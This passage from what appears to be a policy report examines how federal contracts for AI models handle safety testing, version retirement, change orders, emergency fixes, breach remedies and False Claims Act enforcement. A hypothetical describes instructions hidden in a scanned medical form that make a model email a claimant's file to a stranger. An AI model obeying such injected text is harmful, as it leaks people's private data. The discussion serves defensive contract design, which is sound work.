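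The agency can resolve much of this conflict by publishing the standard and keeping only the questions secret. Much as in a university exam, the supplier would know the dangers covered, the scoring rule, the number of trials, the computing budget and the passing score, and would get a set of practice questions. After each round, the testing body could publish the questions it was retiring, unless the questions themselves were dangerous. An outside expert could hear appeals over whether an answer had been harmful, but the supplier would have to see the disputed questions to appeal, so the testing body could not reuse them.

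Not every test needs secret questions. If a supplier trains its model to answer a benefits office's 400 most common questions correctly, the office has what it wanted. Secrecy matters when the questions are a small sample of a vast number of possible attacks.

When the supplier hosts the model, test questions are hard to keep secret because they pass through the supplier's computers. A ban on training with government data helps, but a breach would be hard to prove. Mixing the test with officials' ordinary requests makes it harder to spot. A technical remedy is to run the test in a secure environment where the supplier can't see the questions and the tester can't copy the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

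The supplier also needs protection against revisions it can't meet at a reasonable cost. The contract could let the supplier leave without penalty if a new test would require work costing more than an agreed sum. Promising that the passing score will never exceed what existing models achieve would be riskier, because the standard would then have to permit help with biological weapons if every model on the market provided it. If no model passes a test for a danger like this, the agency should keep the standard and use the models only for tasks where the danger doesn't arise.

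Finally, the contract has to cover what happens if the testing body misses a revision or loses its staff, as the Pentagon's testing office did in 2025. The old test could remain in force for 90 days, after which the agency would appoint a substitute testing body from a list both sides agreed on at signing.

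## How can a contract govern a model that is replaced or retrained during its term?

An agency can learn from an up-to-date test that a new version of its model is unsafe, but the result helps little if the supplier has already switched off the old version. The contract therefore has to control when the model changes as well as the standard each version must meet. It also has to cover changes the government makes, such as a new AI policy or an order that takes a model off the market.

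### What changes after signing

Retraining or replacing a model, as a developer may do, can change the system's answers on every task. Smaller changes can matter as much. If an integrator lets the model send email or run programs, the system becomes more dangerous even though the model's weights stay the same.

| What changes | Who usually controls it | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Notice, time with both versions, and approval |
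| System instructions | Developer, integrator and agency, each for its own part | A log of every change |
| Filters | Developer or cloud host | Approval before anyone loosens one |
| Tools | Integrator or agency | Approval before anyone switches on a new one |
| Retirement of a version | Developer or cloud host | Time to test the successor, and a right to leave |
| Government policy | Congress, the White House, GSA or the agency | A rule on who pays |

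Suppliers also change the settings and testing tools available for a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the October 21, 2026 version of its programming interface rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random an answer is. An agency that had fixed the temperature to make its safety tests repeatable would have to rewrite them before using that version. Zava noticed that OpenAI planned to close its tool for evaluating models on November 30, the same day Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5.

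An agency can't keep using a model after its developer retires it, because requests to that model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it has set since December 2025. It typically promises to keep a new model available for about a year. At that pace, a contract as long as OpenAI's 27-month agreement with GSA would outlast about two versions.

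Suppliers can also change their retirement terms. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice. If a contract had guaranteed only "the supplier's standard notice", the agency would have lost two-thirds of its notice period without anyone amending the contract.

When a model is retired, and how much notice customers get, depends on the company hosting it. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and the cloud company DigitalOcean gives only 14 days' notice of retirements on its platform. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" while it still works, whereas DigitalOcean uses the word for a model that is no longer available. The contract should therefore define retirement as the day requests to the model stop working.

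### Who can change the contract

Under many Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contracts, the government can order a change first and settle the price later. *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (1987) lets the contracting officer do this as long as the change stays within the contract's general scope. For custom-made goods, the officer can change the specifications, the packing and shipping, and the place of delivery. A version of the clause for services lets the officer change what the contractor does, as well as when and where.

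Under the clause reproduced in FindLaw's *Changes—Fixed–Price*, the contracting officer must make an "equitable adjustment" to the price, the schedule or both if a change order affects the contractor's costs or the time it needs. The contractor normally has 30 days to claim the adjustment, and must carry on with the changed work even if the two sides disagree about the amount. For example, if an agency orders an integrator to log every email that its custom AI system sends, and the work costs $50,000, the price should rise by about that much plus a reasonable profit.

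Agencies mostly buy hosted AI on commercial terms, which don't let them order changes unilaterally. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the parties can change a commercial contract only by written agreement. An agency can still secure the right to order safety changes later if the parties agree before signing on the kinds of change it may order and how it will pay for them. If such a term departs from customary commercial practice, the contracting officer needs a waiver, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

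GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) lets a supplier revise its license terms after award only if the revision isn't material, and counts a lower level of service as material. But the rule covers only changes to the license terms, so a supplier can weaken a filter without violating the rule if it leaves those terms alone.

GSA can change all the contracts on a schedule at once through a "mass modification". Each contractor formally agrees to the change but has little real choice. According to Venable, GSA's contracting officers often refuse to grant exceptions, and GSA may decline to extend the contract of a company that doesn't respond. GSA once threatened to cut off new orders to contractors that had not accepted certain modifications, including the vaccine mandate. It planned to give contractors 60 days to accept its AI clause. The law firm Bradley (2026) said this was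 not enough time to prepare.

JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* counted 94 clauses and provisions affected by one of these modifications. GSA scheduled its final AI clause for inclusion in another on November 6, 2026. A contractor that accepts a modification agrees to its terms, so it can't claim compensation as it could for a change the government ordered. It has to recover the cost through its prices.

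New policy can also remove requirements. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which covers information security and supply chains, directs contracting officers to remove certain requirements from existing contracts before they next extend them. An agency that wants to keep a safety requirement despite such changes should base it on the needs of the particular purchase rather than on a policy that may be repealed.

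### Frozen, moving and negotiated standards

Contracts often refer to outside standards, which their publishers revise. The simplest approach is for the contract to specify the version current at signing. GSA's AI clause cites "NIST SP 800-53, Rev. 5", a federal catalogue of security controls, in its treatment of open source software, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the government publishes a sixth revision, the clause will still refer to the fifth until someone amends it. The supplier knows what it has to do and can price it. The agency bears the risk that the standard becomes obsolete, and has to pay for anything newer, perhaps at a higher price because it can't easily switch suppliers.

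A contract can instead adopt a standard "as amended", so that each revision applies automatically. GSA's June draft came close to this in its requirement to keep government data separate from other customers' data. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, a supplier could meet this requirement by continuing to comply with its level of FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services. The supplier pays for any extra work a revision requires. If bidders see a 50% chance of $200,000 in extra work, they will add at least $100,000 to their bids, and the agency will pay it even if the work never arises.

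The agency also has to consider who can amend the standard, because a government can weaken it and a supplier can shorten its own notice period. One solution is to require the supplier to meet the version in force at signing or any later version, whichever is stricter. Since a revision may tighten one rule and drop another, the contract should make this comparison rule by rule.

The third method is a joint change board, on which the agency and the supplier decide whether to adopt a new standard. The contracting officer should sit on the board to sign its decisions. Drafters should pay most attention to the default that applies if the board disagrees. Keeping the old standard would let the supplier block a change by stalling, while adopting whatever the agency proposes would again make the supplier accept unknown costs. A fairer default would apply the stricter rule for 90 days while an independent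 expert sets the price. The supplier could then accept that price or leave the contract.

| Method | Supplier's cost and risk | Agency's cost and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at signing | Small, because it knows the standard when it bids | Pays for each update, and may rely on an obsolete standard |
| "As amended" | Pays for updates of unknown cost | Pays higher bids, and loses protection if the standard weakens |
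| Change board with a default | Pays for the interim work if the expert awards less than it cost | Pays what the expert decides, and for staff time |

An agency can use all three approaches in one contract. It can freeze minimum passing scores and leave new tools and newly discovered dangers to the board. For widely used security standards, it can require the vendor to follow amendments up to an annual cost limit. If a small agency lacks the staff for a board, GSA could run one for everyone who buys the same model.

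### A change procedure

A contract for a hosted model could set the following timetable for a planned replacement, counting from the day of notice.

| Day | What happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier names the new version, lists the changes, sends its own safety results and gives the old version's retirement date, at least 60 days away | The clock doesn't start |
| 5 | The agency can use both versions, set up as its officials use them | The supplier keeps the old version running for an extra day for each day lost |
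| 5–25 | The agency runs its tests on both versions | The new version stays off |
| 30 | A program manager and an outside safety official approve the new version, approve it for some tasks, or reject it | Silence counts as rejection |
| 30–45 | The agency moves a tenth of its work to the new version, then the rest | The agency stays on the old version |
| 45–60 | The supplier keeps the old version ready and goes back to it within four hours of a request | The agency suspends the affected tasks |
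| 60 | The old version retires | If the agency has approved no successor, it may leave without penalty, with its data and help moving |

The agency's silence on a proposed model change must count as rejection, because busy officials will miss deadlines and the agency would otherwise adopt untested models by accident. The supplier should pay for its own safety tests and for setting up the new version, since it chose to make the change. The agency can pay for the tokens it uses in testing. If it spends $80,000 a month and sends a tenth of its requests to both versions for a month, the duplicate requests add about $8,000, assuming both versions have the same price.

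The timetable works only if the agency learns of the retirement early enough. An integrator can't honestly promise the agency 60 days' notice if its own host gives only 14. Under GSA's clause, the integrator can take five business days to pass the notice on, which would leave the agency about a week. The agency should ask about the host's notice period while comparing bids.

### One replacement and one emergency

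Even 60 days' notice can be tight, as the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Anthropic announced on November 23, 2026, that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. A benefits office, for example, might use Opus 4.5 through an integrator to summarize claims and draft letters.

Because of Thanksgiving, the integrator could pass on the notice as late as December 1 and still meet GSA's deadline. The office then has 52 days. Opus 5.5 is already on sale, so by December 4 officials can run 600 past cases through both models. Suppose the new model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes but in four cases puts one claimant's details into another's letter, which the old model never did. The integrator traces the fault to an instruction written for the old model and rewrites it. By December 30, another 600 trials have produced no such letters.

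Even after 600 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 50 letters in 10,000. On January 4, the two officials approve the new model for summaries, and for letters only if a clerk checks each one.

Two days later, a researcher publishes a way to hide instructions in a scanned medical form that make either model email the claimant's file to a stranger. The office can't spend three weeks testing a fix before applying it. The contract needs an emergency rule that lets the supplier act at once, but only by blocking or removing something. The supplier has to tell the agency within four hours. The agency runs a short set of tests within two working days and a full retest within 14. If the fix fails, the office turns off the email tool until a better one is ready.

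The supplier installs a new filter that afternoon. It stops the attack but also rejects 5% of genuine medical forms, so clerks process those by hand for a week while the supplier improves the filter. The supplier pays for the filter because keeping its service secure is part of what it sold. Unless the contract gives the office a credit, the office pays for the clerks' time.

The supplier has to install the filter on both models, or switching back to the old one would bring back the vulnerability. The office moves a tenth of its work to the new model on January 7 and the rest on January 13, which leaves nine days to switch back. If it finds a serious fault in February, it will need a second supplier or more clerks.

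Suppliers may be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies to avoid the wait. The ban on adding features or loosening filters removes most of the benefit of doing so.

### How long to keep a tested version

Version pinning keeps an agency on one named model version until the agency approves a later one. This keeps the tested version in use and helps the agency treat people equally. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that when a system's behavior shifts, officials may not understand why it treats similar cases differently. They recommend that contracts cover approval of model updates and guarantee stable behavior for critical functions. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave testing to future work.

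A model pinned to one version can keep known flaws. Anthropic, for example, defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates. A model that refused 98% of cyberattack requests in January might refuse only 90% of the new phrasings in circulation by December, even though the model itself had not changed. The supplier can also still change the filters around a pinned model, which buyers may not expect, because the version name identifies only the model.

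When the supplier hosts the model, an agency can keep using a pinned version only until the supplier retires it. Suppliers have a good reason to retire versions, as Anthropic says the cost of keeping its models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The contract could include an option to buy another 90 days of access at a set price, though this might be expensive for a single customer. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep a version for as long as it likes, but it has to find and fix the flaws itself.

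An agency should therefore pin the model version by default but set an expiry date. For a system that reads documents from the public, which may contain hidden attacks, the agency could keep the pin for 60 days after a successor passes its tests. For an internal translation tool, it could safely keep the pin for six months. If any version falls below a minimum safety score, the agency should immediately end the pin for the affected tasks.

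Retiring a model can also complicate investigations. If a claimant challenges a decision two years later, the office may want to rerun the model that helped make it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term, but the commitment does not give customers access to them. A contract could require the supplier to rerun a preserved version for an official investigation, at a price set in advance.

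### When the government withdraws the model

On June 12, 2026, days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had to withdraw both. The Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily restrict access by nationality, so it switched the models off for every customer. It restored them on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

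No notice period could have protected customers from this order. Standard commercial terms excuse a supplier for failures beyond its reasonable control and without its fault, such as those caused by acts of the government, so an agency probably couldn't have held Anthropic in default. An agency paying by the token would have stopped paying when the service stopped, but one that had paid a flat fee in advance might have paid for 19 days without service. A flat-fee contract should therefore suspend or refund the fee for any such outage.

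The order covered only the two new models, so a customer that had kept an older Claude model connected could presumably go back to it. This is another reason to keep the old version ready for some weeks after a switch. A second supplier gives more protection, since a later order might cover everything one company sells.

An agency might also be able to keep the service running for some of its staff. It knows their nationalities, which the developer usually doesn't, so the contract could let it certify which users an order still permits. In June this would not have been enough on its own, because Anthropic would also have had to run the models without its foreign employees.

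When a withdrawn model becomes available again, the agency should treat it as a new version. The Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A customer could therefore get back a model with the same name but different behavior. The agency should rerun at least its short emergency tests before officials use the model again.

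### Should a safety pause excuse late delivery?

A developer may also choose to delay a new version because it has found something dangerous. Standard commercial terms probably don't excuse this delay, since the developer decided to stop and may have caused the danger itself. If the contract charges $10,000 for each late day, a 30-day pause costs the developer $300,000, which gives its managers a reason to decide that the danger isn't so serious.

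But an automatic excuse would be easy to abuse. A developer that was behind schedule could claim it had paused for safety, and the agency would have trouble disproving the claim. Bidders could also promise unrealistic dates, knowing they could use the excuse later.

The best compromise is to give the developer more time but no payment for the undelivered version. The agency would waive lateness charges for up to 60 days a year and would not treat the delay as a default. The developer would have to explain the danger to the agency within two days and show its evidence to an independent tester, who would report within ten working days on whether the concern was genuine. The developer would also have to keep the old version running if that was safe. After 60 days, the agency could end the contract without penalty.

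The excuse should apply even when the developer's own mistake created the danger. The agency most needs to hear about serious mistakes, and those are the ones a developer has the most to lose by admitting. Careless developers would benefit too, but they would still go unpaid for the delay and might lose the customer.

If the developer withdraws a version that officials already use, the agency suffers more, because its work stops. The agency should still waive the penalties, but its right to end the contract should start immediately if the developer can't offer a safe older version. Officials also rate contractors' past performance, and other agencies read those ratings before awarding new work. If officials mark a developer down for a pause that the tester found justified, the next developer will be less willing to pause.

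## What happens when a supplier breaches a safety requirement?

A supplier should escape most penalties if it admits to a danger and pauses sales, but not if it keeps selling a version it knows is below standard. Suppose an agency spends $80,000 a month on a hosted model under a contract that requires it to refuse at least 96% of cyberattack requests, and a new version refuses only 91%. The agency's options range from rejecting the new version to barring the supplier from government work.

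### From rejection to exclusion

| Remedy | How long it takes | Would an agency that depends on the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the new version | No time, if testing comes before acceptance | Yes, while the old version still runs |
| Withhold payment | Until the next bill | Probably, because the service continues |
| Send a cure notice | Usually at least ten days | Probably, as a warning |
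| Suspend use | Minutes or hours | Only for tasks that staff or another model can take over |
| End the contract | Days for convenience, weeks for default | Rarely, without a second supplier |
| Give a poor performance rating | Up to a year | Perhaps, if officials can defend it |
| Exclude the supplier | Months, then usually up to three years | Hardly ever |

Rejecting a hosted model is harder than rejecting physical goods because officials may start using a new version before anyone has tested it, and paying that month's bill can look like acceptance. Under the FAR's standard commercial terms, the government can make a supplier redo defective services at no extra charge, but after acceptance it has to act within a reasonable time of finding the fault. The contract should therefore require separate written acceptance of each version and state that trial use doesn't count as acceptance.

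If the contract lets the agency withhold 20% of an $80,000 monthly bill, the supplier loses $16,000 a month. Agencies normally owe interest if they don't pay a proper bill within 30 days, so the contract has to state how much the agency can withhold and which failed test allows it. Officials will find this remedy easy to use because the model keeps running, but that also means it protects nobody unless the agency limits what the model does.

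A cure notice is a formal letter that describes the failure and gives the supplier time to fix it before the government ends the contract for default. A notice that allows ten days gives the supplier long enough to repair a filter but probably not to retrain a model. A supplier could also fail, fix the fault and fail again indefinitely, so the contract could treat a third failure of the same test within a year as a default, with no further chance to cure it.

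Suspension protects the public fastest, and GSA's clause allows it at any time. But Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Officials who depend that heavily on a model are unlikely to suspend it entirely over a failed test, though they may be more willing to suspend it for one task.

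The government must be able to prove a breach to end a contract for default (or "for cause", in commercial contracts). It can then seek damages, such as the extra cost of a replacement. It can also end a contract for convenience without any breach, but must pay for work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If a tribunal later finds that there was no default, it normally treats the termination as one for convenience, so the government owes those payments but doesn't have to take the supplier back.

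Officials usually rate a supplier's performance once a year, and the supplier can respond. The supplier may have retired the model by the time another agency reads the rating, so ratings are more useful as a record of how the company behaved, such as whether it reported failures promptly.

Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. The company first gets notice and about 30 days to respond. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has fixed its controls may avoid it. Because there are so few frontier developers, debarring one would also hurt the government by leaving it with few alternatives. The government excluded Anthropic in 2026, but it used other powers, and the dispute was over limits on use, not a failed safety test.

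### How disputes proceed

The Contract Disputes Act governs disagreements under ordinary federal contracts. If the agency withholds money or ends the contract, it is up to the supplier to challenge the decision.

1. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who may be the person who withheld the money.
2. The officer has 60 days to decide or, for a larger claim, to give a date for the decision. If no decision comes, the supplier can treat the claim as denied.
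3. The supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.
4. The losing side can go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

An appeal can easily take more than a year. In the meantime the supplier typically has to keep performing the contract, and if it wins, it usually gets money. Tillipman considers this process far too slow for a supplier that wants to stop the government from misusing its model. The delay mostly helps an agency enforcing a safety requirement, because the agency can keep the money and leave the model switched off during the appeal.

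The delay hurts the agency when it needs something only the supplier can provide. A board can award money but can't order a developer to hand over test logs or restore a filter. The contract should therefore make refusal cost the supplier money, for example by providing that the agency owes nothing for a version until it receives that version's logs.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Act. Tillipman notes that the parties can write a similar procedure into the agreement or borrow one from the FAR, but nothing requires them to. If they don't, they may have to argue about which court can hear the case before they address the failed test. They may also disagree about whether the supplier has to keep the service running during the dispute.

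A substitute procedure could be much faster than the Act's. For example, it could require an official to decide within ten days, an independent tester to rerun the disputed test within another 20, and an arbitrator to settle any question of money within 90. Any suspension would stay in force throughout. But the two sides could no longer rely on decades of court decisions interpreting the Act, so small agencies may do better to copy the Act's procedure and add only the independent retest.

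### When defense suppliers checked their own security

AI safety clauses are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The closest tested precedent is the Pentagon's clause 252.204-7012, which requires suppliers to protect sensitive but unclassified defense information on their computers. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) explains that suppliers must apply 110 security controls, generally report incidents within 72 hours, and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information.

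The clause was definite enough to enforce, but for years almost nobody checked whether suppliers complied. In its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 contractors and was able to assess nine. All nine had deficiencies, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known vulnerabilities left unfixed. This result is alarming, although the sample was too small and selective to give a rate for the whole industry.

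Contracting offices had no process for verifying suppliers' security, before or after award, and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported security incidents, a low figure if the nine audited contractors were at all typical. The audit also found that classified information had remained on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the agency nor the contractor dealt with it promptly.

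The Pentagon began requiring suppliers to score their own security and post the result. A supplier starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most missing controls, so scores can fall to −203. According to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), LOGZONE, a Navy logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors later scored it at −170.

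In 2020 the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify compliance, and simplified it in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program's three levels. At the first level, suppliers with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. At the second, those with sensitive defense information need an outside assessment against the 110 controls every three years. At the third level, government assessors also check 24 tougher requirements.

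The first phase of the Pentagon's certification program began in November 2025, with suppliers assessing themselves. Outside certification was to follow on November 10, 2026. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. About three-quarters of its suppliers are small businesses. GAO warned in March 2026 that there might be too few private assessors and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

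On July 13, the Pentagon suspended the second phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. The duty to protect the information remained, but the department would enforce it through self-assessments and selected government checks.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many responses came from companies that would have had to pay for certification. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping certification mandatory, replied that nothing can substitute for third-party checks. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers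 path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the department had not reinstated the November deadline.

In a survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, 65% of contractors reported high confidence in their own assessments in 2026, down from 89% a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their average score was 51 out of 110.

The Pentagon's experience is a strong argument against letting AI developers certify their own safety. The cost objection to outside assessments is much weaker for frontier AI, because the government would need to audit only a handful of developers, while the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rule (CMMC) would have sent more than 100,000 businesses to outside assessors. But Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also complained that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. That problem is more serious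 for AI, since a three-year certificate would outlast most models.

### Suing over false statements

A supplier that lies about its compliance can face liability under the False Claims Act as well as a contract dispute. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to make one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, though the Justice Department may decide to take over the case. The Act covers almost any request for federal money, including bills under other transaction agreements.

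The insider provision could be especially valuable for AI because the engineers who run the tests can see what an agency can't, such as whether the developer skipped a test or reported only its best result.

A former Honeywell employee brought one of the recent cybersecurity cases. The government alleged that the company's aerospace business billed under a defense contract from April 2020 to December 2023 while two of its networks did not meet the required cybersecurity controls. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, or 2.1 times the $972,628 classed as restitution, without admitting liability. The former employee received $375,823, about 18% of the settlement, and the company paid another $350,000 for legal costs. The agreement left the government free to seek debarment.

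The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* announced LOGZONE's settlement over its inflated score in June 2026 and credited government assessors with finding the problem. Raytheon, the company behind OCX, and Nightwing, which bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged conduct between 2015 and 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. No court found any of these companies liable.

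These amounts are small for large defense companies, and they came late. The Honeywell case took nearly four and a half years from the employee's lawsuit to the settlement. If a typical model stays available for about a year, an agency could use four models in succession in that time. The Act won't get a dangerous model switched off, but it may still deter a developer's managers from signing a false statement.

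Low prices weaken the threat of triple damages for false claims. Suppose the agency paid $480,000 over six months for a version that the supplier falsely said had passed its test. If a court valued the service at half its price, the loss would be $240,000 and triple damages would be $720,000. Under one of the $1 deals from 2025, the supplier would risk little beyond the penalties, which exceed $14,000 for each false claim.

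### The Escobar test

A breach does not always make a supplier's bill fraudulent. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic whose staff lacked required qualifications and supervision. The Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if it bills for specific services but conceals that it broke an important rule, because the bill is then a misleading half-truth. The breach must also be "material", meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay.

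The Court called materiality a demanding test, and minor breaches don't meet it. A contract can label a rule as a condition of payment, but the label alone doesn't make the rule material. It helps the government's case if officials usually refuse to pay when suppliers break the rule. If they pay in full despite knowing about the breach, that is strong evidence that the rule wasn't material.

An AI clause written with this test in mind might read as follows:

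> With each monthly bill, the supplier shall state the latest agreed test result for every version in use, and whether it knows of any later result below 96%. Because a version that scores below 96% could help attackers damage public systems, the agency shall withhold 20% of the bill for any such version until it passes, unless the safety official signs a waiver that gives reasons.

The first sentence makes the supplier state facts that are either true or false. GSA's "reasonable efforts" wording is much harder to use this way. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the company actually believed. A supplier that sincerely read a vague duty in its own favor would therefore have a good defense.

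The second sentence explains why the number matters to payment, and the third commits the agency to acting on it, which officials then have to do. If they learn that a version refuses only 91% of requests but keep paying the full price for six months, they give the supplier its best defense. An agency that can't do without the model should pay the reduced price and record why it is still using the model. Courts sometimes accept that the government had other reasons to keep paying, but officials shouldn't count on that.

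Suppliers might cite the suspension of CMMC as evidence that the Pentagon doesn't care much about security. The Pentagon made that argument harder to defend by stating, in the same announcement, that the underlying duty still applied. An agency that drops an AI test because of its cost should likewise state that the standard behind the test still applies.

### Losses that the remedies don't reach

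Nearly all these remedies protect the government as a customer. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital has no rights under the agency's contract and would have to sue under ordinary law. The Honeywell agreement left open claims for personal injury and property damage, but provided no money for anyone outside the case.

A detailed government specification could even make such a lawsuit harder. Courts have protected some military suppliers that followed precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government about dangers they knew of. A developer that built a special version of its model for the Pentagon might try this defense. The defense would presumably be much weaker for a commercial model that the government did not help design.

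The agency may also have to absorb most of its own losses. The FAR's standard commercial terms excuse a supplier from liability for consequential damages (knock-on losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a database that an AI agent deleted) caused by defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Under GSA's cap, a supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. An agency could negotiate a warranty for one or two grave dangers, with a separate cap of perhaps twice the order's value. But the supplier would raise its price to cover the risk, and a small reseller might still be unable to pay a claim.

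An upstream developer with no government contract is harder to hold to a requirement, because the agency can send a cure notice only to the company it has a contract with. That company then has to pursue the developer under their own agreement. The False Claims Act can also reach companies that supply contractors. Swiss Automation, which machined parts for defense contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 to settle allegations that it caused false claims by inadequately securing drawings of those parts, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

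Poor product security can also lead to a False Claims Act case. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* describes a multimillion-dollar settlement with Illumina over gene-sequencing machines it sold to government agencies. But a developer that sells the same model to everyone may not know what an integrator promised an agency, so it would be hard to show that the developer knowingly caused a false bill. The agency can reduce this problem by requiring the integrator to get a signed statement of test results from the developer and attach it to the bill.

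The biggest obstacle to enforcement is usually the agency's reluctance to penalize a supplier it needs. Officials also face few consequences for leniency. After the 2019 audit, for example, the head of the agency involved in the two-year exposure of classified information reviewed the contracting officer's performance and found no reason to act.

A contract can partly overcome this by making the milder penalties automatic. The agency's payment office would withhold 20% as soon as the independent tester reported a failure, and an official would have to sign a written order to release the money. Busy or friendly officials might sign one every month, but auditors could see who had signed and why. The agency's lawyers would also have to warn those officials that each full payment could weaken a later fraud case.

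## What happens when government and supplier disagree about the limits on use?

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. The restrictions barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without a human decision) and for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute also affects safety requirements, because one clause of a contract may require a safeguard that another forbids.

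### From prototype to blacklist

When Anthropic won its prototype agreement in July 2025, the Pentagon had already been using Claude Gov for months through partners that had accepted both restrictions. These partners' usage policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had also cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

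In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Tillipman points out that the memo also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover a model's trained refusals as well as contract terms.

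Two incidents increased the Pentagon's distrust. According to Emil Michael, its technology chief, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

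On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, while accepting that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

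### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review designations under one of them, so Anthropic sued there and in California.

| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
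| Who creates the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Must they mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
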